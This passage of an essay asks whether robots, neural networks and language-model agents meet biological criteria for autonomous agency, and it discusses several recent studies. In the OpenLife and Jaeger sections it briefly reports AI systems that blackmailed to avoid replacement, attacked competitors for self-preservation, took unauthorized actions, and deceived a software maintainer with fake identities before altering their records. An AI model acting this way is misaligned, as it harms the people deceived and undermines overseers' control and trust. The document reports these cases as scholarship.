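In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. They propose robots with soft, vulnerable bodies and sensors that register the body's condition. Such a robot's overriding goal would be to preserve itself, and Man and Damasio think it might develop an equivalent of feelings.

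A vulnerable body answers part of the objection, because a tear in the robot's skin is real damage regardless of the numbers in its program. Engineers would still have installed the goal of self-preservation, but a goal from outside can become a system's own if failing to achieve it endangers the system. The proposal is weaker as an account of precariousness, because a cell rebuilds what it loses as well as being easy to damage.

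Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested a software version of the idea in *Need is All You Need* (2022). They trained neural networks to classify images of handwritten digits or items of clothing. Classifying an image could raise or lower a network's learning rate, which determines how much it changes with each new example. Accurate recognition therefore helped the network to regulate its ability to learn. The researchers then kept changing which labels went with which images. Networks whose classifications affected their learning rate adapted better than networks without this feature, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

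The experiment shows that vulnerability can improve a learner's performance. It also produces something that looks like closure. The strengths of the network's connections are a constraint because they determine how it classifies an image and stay the same while it does so. The learning rate constrains the process that produces those strengths, and the classifications in turn affect the learning rate.

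But neither constraint would decay without the other. If somebody pauses the program, both stay in the computer's memory until it resumes. With a learning rate of zero, the network could not learn, but it would still classify images as before. The network arguably meets the condition of interactional asymmetry, because how it classifies an image affects what the image does to it. It fails the individuality condition for the same reason as the simulated cell of 1974, which did nothing to maintain the computer it ran on. It also fails the normativity condition, because its mistakes can make it a worse learner but cannot destroy it.

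### A robot that grows by picking up parts

In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) describe a machine they built that replaces parts of its own body. They define robot metabolism by two criteria. A robot must grow without active physical help, except from other robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and material in the form of robots or robot parts from outside.

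The robots are built from Truss Links, motorized bars with magnetic connectors at both ends. Each link weighs 280 grams and extends from 28 to 43 centimetres. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined to make a flat diamond with a tail. This shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

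In separate demonstrations, structures that had broken apart on impact regained their shape, and a robot dropped a dead link and replaced it with one it had found. One robot also helped a flat arrangement of links form a tetrahedron.

The measured gain was that the walking stick made the tetrahedron over 66.5% faster down a 10° slope. The average speeds of the physical robots work out as follows:

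| Form | Links | Distance per step | Time per step | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single link | 1 | 5.8 cm | 36 s | 9.7 cm per minute |
| Triangle | 3 | 1.4 cm | 36 s | 2.3 cm per minute |
| Tetrahedron | 6 | 6.6 cm | 36 s | 10.9 cm per minute |
| Tetrahedron with walking stick | 7 | 4.8 cm | 16 s | 18.2 cm per minute |

The tetrahedron with the stick covered less ground per step and was faster only because it took each step in less than half the time. Its steps varied widely, with a standard deviation of about three quarters of the average. Growth did not always increase speed, since the triangle was only about a quarter as fast as a single link. The triangle's advantage is that it can steer around obstacles.

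In Columbia Engineering's announcement, Wyder says that truly autonomous robots must think for themselves as well as physically sustain themselves. In these experiments, a human operator did the thinking, using a keyboard to send commands to individual links or start scripts that ran without checking the results. The researchers also used simulations to find surroundings in which the flat shape was likely to fold up, then built a course nearly 4 metres long with the ledge and obstacle in the right places. The links arrived fully assembled, with charged batteries.

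The robot therefore fails the condition of interactional asymmetry, much like the kitten that its mother keeps warm. This is a limitation of the experiment, because a later version could have a controller on board. The robot also fails the other two conditions, and those failures are harder to fix. A loose link is no worse off than one in a robot, so neither the link nor the robot has much at stake. The robot's shape depends on its links, but the links work just as well after somebody takes the robot apart, so they do not depend on the shape.

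Replacing dead links gives the robot some ability to maintain itself. The other links may be able to replace any link that fails, so the robot could in principle outlast all its original parts, as a cell does. But the supply of links can only shrink unless a factory adds to it. Unlike a decayed link in the 1974 model of a cell, a dead Truss Link does not turn back into raw material for a new one. If 35 of the 70 links in ten seven-link robots fail, the rest can form at most five robots.

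### Whether ready-made parts rule out autonomy

All three machines get most of their constraints from people:

| Machine | Constraints it produces | What it repairs or replaces | What arrives ready-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoBot-III | None, apart from those the bacteria make in themselves | No mechanical parts, though it feeds the bacteria and removes their waste | Body, pumps, motors, fuel cells, controls and the first bacteria |
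| Network with a vulnerable learning rate | The strengths of its connections | Its learning rate | Its design, its learning rule and the computer |
| Truss Link robot | Its shape, under an operator's control | Dead links, by attaching found ones | Every link, with its motor, magnets and charged battery |

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) doubt that any machine could have agency of its own, partly because a machine, unlike an organism, cannot generate the material it is made of. When a machine seems to act, they attribute the agency to the people who built it.

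Organisms also depend on things they do not make, but this is a weak reply by itself, because a Truss Link is more like a finished organ than raw material. The nine amino acids (of the twenty in its proteins) that the human body cannot make and has to get from food are raw material. A robot that collected scrap metal and turned it into motors would be in a similar position.

Organisms sometimes use finished parts too. Some sea slugs eat relatives of jellyfish and move the unfired stinging capsules to the tips of outgrowths on their backs, where the capsules sting attackers. A new bacterium starts with a membrane and ribosomes that its parent made. Using ready-made parts therefore does not disqualify a system, as long as it can rebuild enough of the machinery that obtains and uses them. The slug makes its own gut and skin, and the bacterium soon makes its own ribosomes. The Truss Link robot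 can't build any of its machinery from anything simpler than a complete link.

Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure supports this answer because it allows the members of a closed set to also depend on things outside it, as the bacterium depends on its flask. A robot could therefore use ready-made parts, such as bought batteries, and still have a closed set of constraints. The machines in the table fall short because their physical parts do not form such a set.

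A different reply defines closure by how parts depend on one another, whatever they are made of. Barandiaran and colleagues accept on similar grounds that an agent need not be alive. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise define autonomy as a system's ability to regenerate its own constraints while material passes through it. They regard purpose that comes from within as one sign among several and hold that it cannot by itself distinguish every organism from every possible machine.

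Soto and Sonnenschein reject this separation of organization from material. They contrast an organism with a hammer, which people can make from any material that does the job. They argue that what an organism's parts do is inseparable from the particular molecules that make them up, and call this the "radical materiality" of life. If so, agency is inseparable from those molecules too.

Their argument shows that a cell could not live if its proteins were replaced with steel, but it leaves open whether another set of materials could maintain itself in some other way. They also point out that every organism, unlike a machine, comes from earlier organisms. That difference is real, but a cell that chemists assembled from scratch could still repair its membrane despite having no ancestors.

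Material does matter in practice, though. Ribosomes are a few tens of nanometres across, so thousands fit inside one bacterium, and they build proteins in water at the cell's temperature. Making a microchip takes a large factory with furnaces at around 1,000 °C. A robot with chips and metal motors cannot carry the equipment for making them, which is a much greater obstacle than the lack of an onboard controller.

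Robots could perhaps run the factories instead. Wyder and colleagues imagine "self-sustaining robot ecologies", which would need a continued supply of robot material. If the robots also mined the metal, generated the power and built the links, the system as a whole might achieve closure. An individual robot would then be more like one cell in an animal's body than a bacterium. The robot would help maintain the system that maintained it, but the factories would be just as much a part of that system.

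## Language-model agents

A human operator made the decisions for the Truss Link robot. A language-model agent can work for hours without an operator, writing software, sending messages and spending money, but it has no body of its own to repair.

A *language model* is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. A program picks one, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network predicts a huge collection of human writing well, then adjusts them further so that people or other programs rate its answers more highly. After training, the weights stay fixed, so conversations don't change them. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares the model to the hero of the film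 *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

Engineers turn the model into an agent by writing a second program that calls it repeatedly. To fix a software bug, for example, the program sends the model a description of the bug and a list of tools. The model replies with a command to run some tests, and the program runs them and includes the results in the next call. This continues until the tests pass. The program can also save notes for later, ask the model to plan or to criticize its own work, and pass messages between several agents.

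Such an agent can meet the convergence criterion. If somebody undoes one of its corrections, the tests fail again and it corrects the code again. It is also very retargetable, since one new sentence can give it a different task. But its basin of attraction depends on whether it detects its mistakes. If each step has a 98% chance of going right and nothing corrects the errors, a 50-step task will go entirely right only about 36% of the time. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an agent with this kind of accuracy trying to bake a cake and leaving a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge.

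### Where the agent begins and ends

The self-maintenance criterion needs a boundary before anyone can apply its three conditions, and there are at least five places to draw it.

| What counts as the system | An individual? | Source of its interactions? | Norms of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file of weights | No, developers made it | No, it does nothing until a computer runs it | No |
| The model answering one prompt | No | Partly, since each word affects the next | No |
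| The agent program, with its notes and tools | No, it makes only its notes | Yes | No, failure does not endanger it |
| The program and the computers | No, it cannot replace worn-out parts | Yes | Hardly, though chips slow down when they overheat |
| The program, the computers and the people who run them | Debatable | Yes | Yes, through the people |

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions to ChatGPT and conclude that it is not an autonomous agent. They find it hard even to say whether the system is the text that the network is processing, the network itself, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes.

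Adding notes and tools does not solve this problem. If somebody copies an agent's files to a second computer, there are two agents with the same notes, and nothing in either of them determines which is the original. Thousands of agents may also share one set of weights.

The agent program does better on interactional asymmetry. It can open one file instead of another, and what it finds affects what it does next, so it changes how it interacts with its surroundings depending on its own state. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that tools and memory help, but still consider the condition only partly met, in part because the model has no norms of its own to guide the interaction. The normativity condition already covers this lack of norms, so they are counting the same failing twice.

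As evidence that ChatGPT has no norms, they point out that it often fails to recognize its mistakes unless somebody asks about them. This argument is weak, because an agent program can run a test after every step, and a bacterium that starves beside an attractant it can't use doesn't recognize its mistake either. Their better argument is that ChatGPT is not precarious, since a wrong answer doesn't change its weights.

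Barandiaran and Almendros call the model an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. They distinguish its *operations*, which an observer can interpret as steps towards an end, from an agent's *actions*, which serve the agent's own purposes. The model's answers look purposeful because it learned from texts by people who had purposes.

The widest boundary includes the technicians who replace broken drives and the company that pays them, partly with the money customers pay for the model's answers. Within this boundary, the model helps to maintain an organization that maintains it. If that organization is closed, the model may have a function by Mossio and colleagues' definition, as an enzyme does in a cell. But having a function doesn't make something an agent, and the agent would be the company rather than the model.

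Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that systems that include people can meet all three conditions. When a person works closely with a computer program, each affects what the other does next, and Tomczyk treats the pair as a single system. The person supplies the system's initiative and values, but she thinks it doesn't matter which part they come from. She draws on Fred Cummins's reply to the example of the kitten warmed by its mother. If an observer treats the cat family as one system, the source of the warmth is inside it, and the family can be an agent.

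This argument gives little support to the claim that the program is an agent. The person can act without the program, which on its own still fails two of the three conditions. The argument also makes the system's boundary depend on an observer's interests, which the individuality condition was meant to rule out.

Tomczyk extends the argument to groups and reports John Mingers's objection that a group does not produce its members. Unlike a ribosome, which stays in its cell, a technician can leave the data centre for a competitor. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had proposed that the parts of a social system are not people but communications, which produce further communications. Mingers replied that this leaves out the people who do the communicating. His reply is weaker now that language-model agents can exchange messages without a person writing any of them. However, Luhmann also required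 the recipient to understand the message, and the agents' messages do not repair the computers that carry them.

### Agents that have to pay their way

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give language-model agents a reason to keep themselves going. They ran six agents for about twelve weeks, five on commercial models and one on a model run on a local computer. A timer activated each agent at intervals, and the program then sent the model files describing who the agent was and how it should act. The agent could rewrite these files. Every call to the model cost money, and the researchers counted running out of money as death.

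At first the timer woke one agent every five minutes, even at night, and the agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. An agent that sleeps longer when money is short changes how it interacts with the world in a way that keeps it running, which resembles adaptivity.

None of the agents earned enough to support itself before a starting balance of $600 ran out, and from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger paid $5, or eight hours' allowance, for a book of essays that one agent, sami, had compiled and published. This was the first money that any of the agents had earned without an assigned task.

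The agents also became more active on their own initiative, but only after the researchers changed their instructions. The original software told each agent that it was a personal assistant and should not pursue self-preservation. The researchers removed these instructions and told the agents they were artificial life. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new wording from behaviour that emerged on its own. People also set up the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested.

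The agent's budget is less artificial than the rule that killed the simulated forager when its tank was empty, because computing costs money. But nothing decays when the money runs out. The weights and the agent's notes stay in storage, and a payment months later could restart it. A frozen embryo can restart too, but once thawed it resumes building and repairing its own body, while the agent resumes spending its budget.

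The files describing the agent come closer to self-production. Their contents affect how the agent behaves, including how it rewrites them for its next session. After the trouble with the timer, sami rewrote one of them as a greeting to itself in the next session. But a file stays the same if nobody rewrites it. Rewriting the files can change the agent's character, but the agent would continue to exist if they were never rewritten.

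Masumori and colleagues also measured how easily a computer could tell the agents apart by their writing. The agents' self-directed writing grew more distinct between early April and mid-May, but their conversations with one another did not. The researchers call this individuation, but the individuality condition requires a system to make its own boundary. Two thermostats with different settings are easy to tell apart even though they don't meet that condition.

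The researchers do not claim that the agents are organizationally closed or autopoietic. They also found that models good at solving the problems they are given are much worse at finding the problems they would have to solve to keep themselves running.

Having a goal of surviving is different from having a precarious existence. The OpenLife agents' goal came at least partly from their instructions. Language models can also pick up such a goal in training, probably because they learn from stories and arguments by people who want to live. Masumori and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which language-model agents short of resources sometimes put self-preservation ahead of their assigned task and attacked competitors. They also cite a report from the AI company Anthropic of models that used blackmail to avoid being replaced.

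Such a goal may strongly affect what an agent does, but different instructions or further training might replace it with the goal of shutting down at midnight without breaking anything in the agent. By contrast, the vesicles that needed a constant supply of fuel were precarious but had no goal of surviving. A bacterium's need for sugar is linked to its search for sugar, because its metabolism creates the need and builds the machinery for the search.

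### Language models that make language models

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, asked whether a language model could reproduce and evolve. Most of the experiments used networks small enough to train from scratch in every generation. Each has a *genome*, a text that is also a computer program. The simplest genome is 1,791 characters long. A surrounding program, which Hintze calls the box, carries out three steps:

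1. It runs the genome, which writes the code for building and training a new network.
2. It runs that code, which trains the new network to recite the genome.
3. It gives the trained network the phrase "Let there be life!" and records what the network recites. This text is the genome of the next generation.

Hintze followed the simplest genome for three generations and had each network recite it 20 times. Of the 60 recitations, 43 were perfect, a rate of about one error in every 5,400 characters. All the errors were fatal, because almost any change stops the program from working. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, some errors in them were harmless and passed to the next generation.

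These replicators could also evolve. Hintze started a population of 100 from a genome whose offspring were exact copies only 5.5% of the time. Each network could use the same amount of computation, so those that copied themselves accurately and with little computation left more working offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. An earlier population, in which only fast replicators had an advantage, died out because a mutant that hardly trained its network replicated fast enough to take over, but its offspring could not replicate.

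A large model could reproduce more simply if an agent copied its weight file. The copy would be exact, so selection would have no variation to act on. Hintze also had a real but small language model teach its offspring. It passed on the genome almost perfectly but only part of its knowledge, and training took days. Hintze considers this method technically and economically infeasible for a large model for now.

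Hintze suggests that language models already come close to the autopoietic definition of life because they write code and training data for other language models. But this helps to make a successor, whereas autopoiesis requires a system to keep producing itself. A mule meets this requirement by maintaining its own body, although it hardly ever reproduces. A language model that copies its weights reproduces without maintaining itself, since the copying doesn't repair the original, which didn't need repair anyway.

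The small replicators have a better claim to closure, at least as a lineage. The genome determines the training code, the code determines the network, and the network determines the next genome. Each is a constraint because it is unchanged by the process it guides, and together they form a loop across generations. The box, like the flask around the three catalysts, is necessary to the loop but not part of it. The lineage may therefore count as closed by Montévil and Mossio's definition.

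Hintze defends the replicators' dependence on the box by pointing out that every organism relies on things it doesn't make, which is a fair defence of their ability to reproduce. But like the simulated cell of 1974, the replicators do nothing to maintain the computer they run on. Their genomes, code and networks are files that would last just as well without one another, so the loop isn't precarious. They also don't regulate anything, because each network outputs its genome when the box prompts it, whether or not its lineage is about to die out.

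### Jaeger on agency and intelligence

Jaeger (2023) claims in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that algorithms are not agents and will not become agents in the current framework of AI research. Jaeger makes a separate claim that they are extremely unlikely to achieve general intelligence.

Like the autonomy theorists, Jaeger thinks that a cell has its own goal, to stay alive, because it produces itself. A cell's DNA encodes the enzymes that read it, whereas software does not make the computer it runs on. People supply an algorithm's goals, even a goal as broad as predicting text, and Jaeger concludes that the algorithm always acts on somebody else's behalf. He adds that people can store an algorithm, erase it and reload it without affecting how well it works.

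The last point is stronger than the one about who supplies the goals, because an algorithm that can be stored indefinitely does not need to succeed at anything to continue existing.

Jaeger also appeals to Robert Rosen, whose model of metabolism and repair led him to claim that no computation could fully capture a living organization. Suppose that a metabolism, M, depends on a repair process, R, that makes it. Another process, B, makes R, and the metabolism makes B. If a, b and c stand for the three ways of making these things, then

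M = a(R), R = b(B) and B = c(M)

Each definition relies on another, so a programmer seems to have nowhere to start. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart replied in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* by writing this kind of loop in the lambda calculus, a notation that can express any computation and where a function can take itself as an input.

A short calculation shows why that helps. The three definitions combine into M = a(b(c(M))). If G(x) stands for a(b(c(x))), the problem is to find an M that equals G(M). Let W be a function that applies its input to itself and then applies G to the result:

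W(x) = G(x(x))

Applying W to itself gives W(W) = G(W(W)), so W(W) is the M we wanted, and B and R follow from it. For some choices of G the calculation never finishes, so a solution on paper does not guarantee a useful simulation. But circularity alone does not make an organization impossible to compute. Mossio, Longo and Stewart left open whether closure captures everything important about living things, and whether a richer definition might be impossible to compute.

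Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate the dynamics of closure, though he is still convinced by the arguments that every simulation will be incomplete. His claim about agency doesn't depend on those arguments, because even a complete simulation of a cell would do nothing to maintain the computer it ran on.

The claim about intelligence is easier to challenge. Jaeger lists seven abilities that general intelligence requires: reasoning, solving problems, learning, using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, coping with ambiguous situations, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He argues that only the first three can be formalized, so algorithms cannot have the other four. In his account, an algorithm operates in a "small world" where every problem is well defined, while organisms live in a large one where they must first work out what the problem is.

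Barandiaran and Almendros report that by 2025 language models had passed several tests of common sense designed to be hard for machines. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. The model looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The testers set its goal, but deceiving a stranger is an ill-defined problem with no fixed list of moves.

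Jaeger also expected that algorithms would rely on people to mediate their effects on the world for the foreseeable future. Fourie cites reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that their systems took unauthorized actions in outside environments. These reports are hard to reconcile with Jaeger's prediction.

These results count heavily against Jaeger's view that algorithms cannot deal with ill-defined situations. They do not establish that general intelligence has arrived, and the OpenLife agents' difficulty in finding the right problems to solve gives him some support. He could reply that the models are only mimicking these abilities. But if no performance could count as more than mimicry, his claim no longer predicts what the systems will be able to do.

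The results do not affect Jaeger's claim about agency, because Mythos 5 could be very good at deceiving people and still have nothing of its own at stake. The two claims seem connected mainly because he defines general intelligence to include setting one's own goals.

### The case for artificial agency

Philosophers who do not start from biology are often more willing to count artificial systems as agents. Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024) that artificial systems that learn from rewards meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to look ahead may even act for reasons.

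This view is attractive because learning connects what a system does with what its earlier outputs achieved. An output becomes more likely because it led to a reward, so its past success helps explain why the system produces it now. The theory of functions similarly explains the heart's presence partly by what its pumping does. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, so the argument may extend to them. The learning usually ends before customers use the model, but this isn't a serious objection, because an animal that could no longer learn could still act on what it had learned.

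However, as with the vase robot that learned from its mistakes, missing the reward does not threaten the learner. Training overwrites poor weight settings, which could be seen as a failure to survive, but those settings do nothing to prevent it.

Butlin accepts that there are various forms of agency, so he can accept that organisms have a kind that reinforcement learners lack. The dispute is then over whether what the learners have counts as agency. Barandiaran and colleagues wanted to explain how a system could act by itself and for itself. An external reward does not explain that, though it may explain why a system chooses one output over another.

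López-Díaz and Gershenson's theory also allows for artificial agents in principle. In the biological route they describe, agency begins when a self-maintaining organization also anticipates possible futures and adjusts its interactions with its surroundings accordingly. An agent program that writes and revises a plan seems to anticipate and adjust in this way, but it does not maintain itself.

They also require *semantic closure*, in which symbols help to build the machinery that interprets them, as DNA does in a cell. A language-model agent's notes influence its behaviour but do not help to build the hardware or software that reads them. Hintze's replicators come closer, because the genome contains the instructions for the network that will output it, but the software and computer that run those instructions come from outside the replicators.

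Researchers could also test a future language-model agent with the kind of intervention that López-Díaz and Gershenson recommend. They could stop outside repairs and payments and see whether the agent replaced failing machines, found electricity and kept itself running. The OpenLife agents could not even pay for their own computing.

For some purposes, it may not matter whether an agent maintains itself. Fourie sorts agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. A company is already a collective, non-human legal agent that can own property and sign contracts. Treating a single AI system as an individual legal agent would be controversial, but Fourie points out that a law could do so without implying that the system was a moral agent. Such a law also would not have to settle whether the system had norms of its own. Systems that fail the self-maintenance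 criterion can still pursue ends with real consequences, and Fourie is concerned with cases where those consequences are hard to attribute to any particular person.
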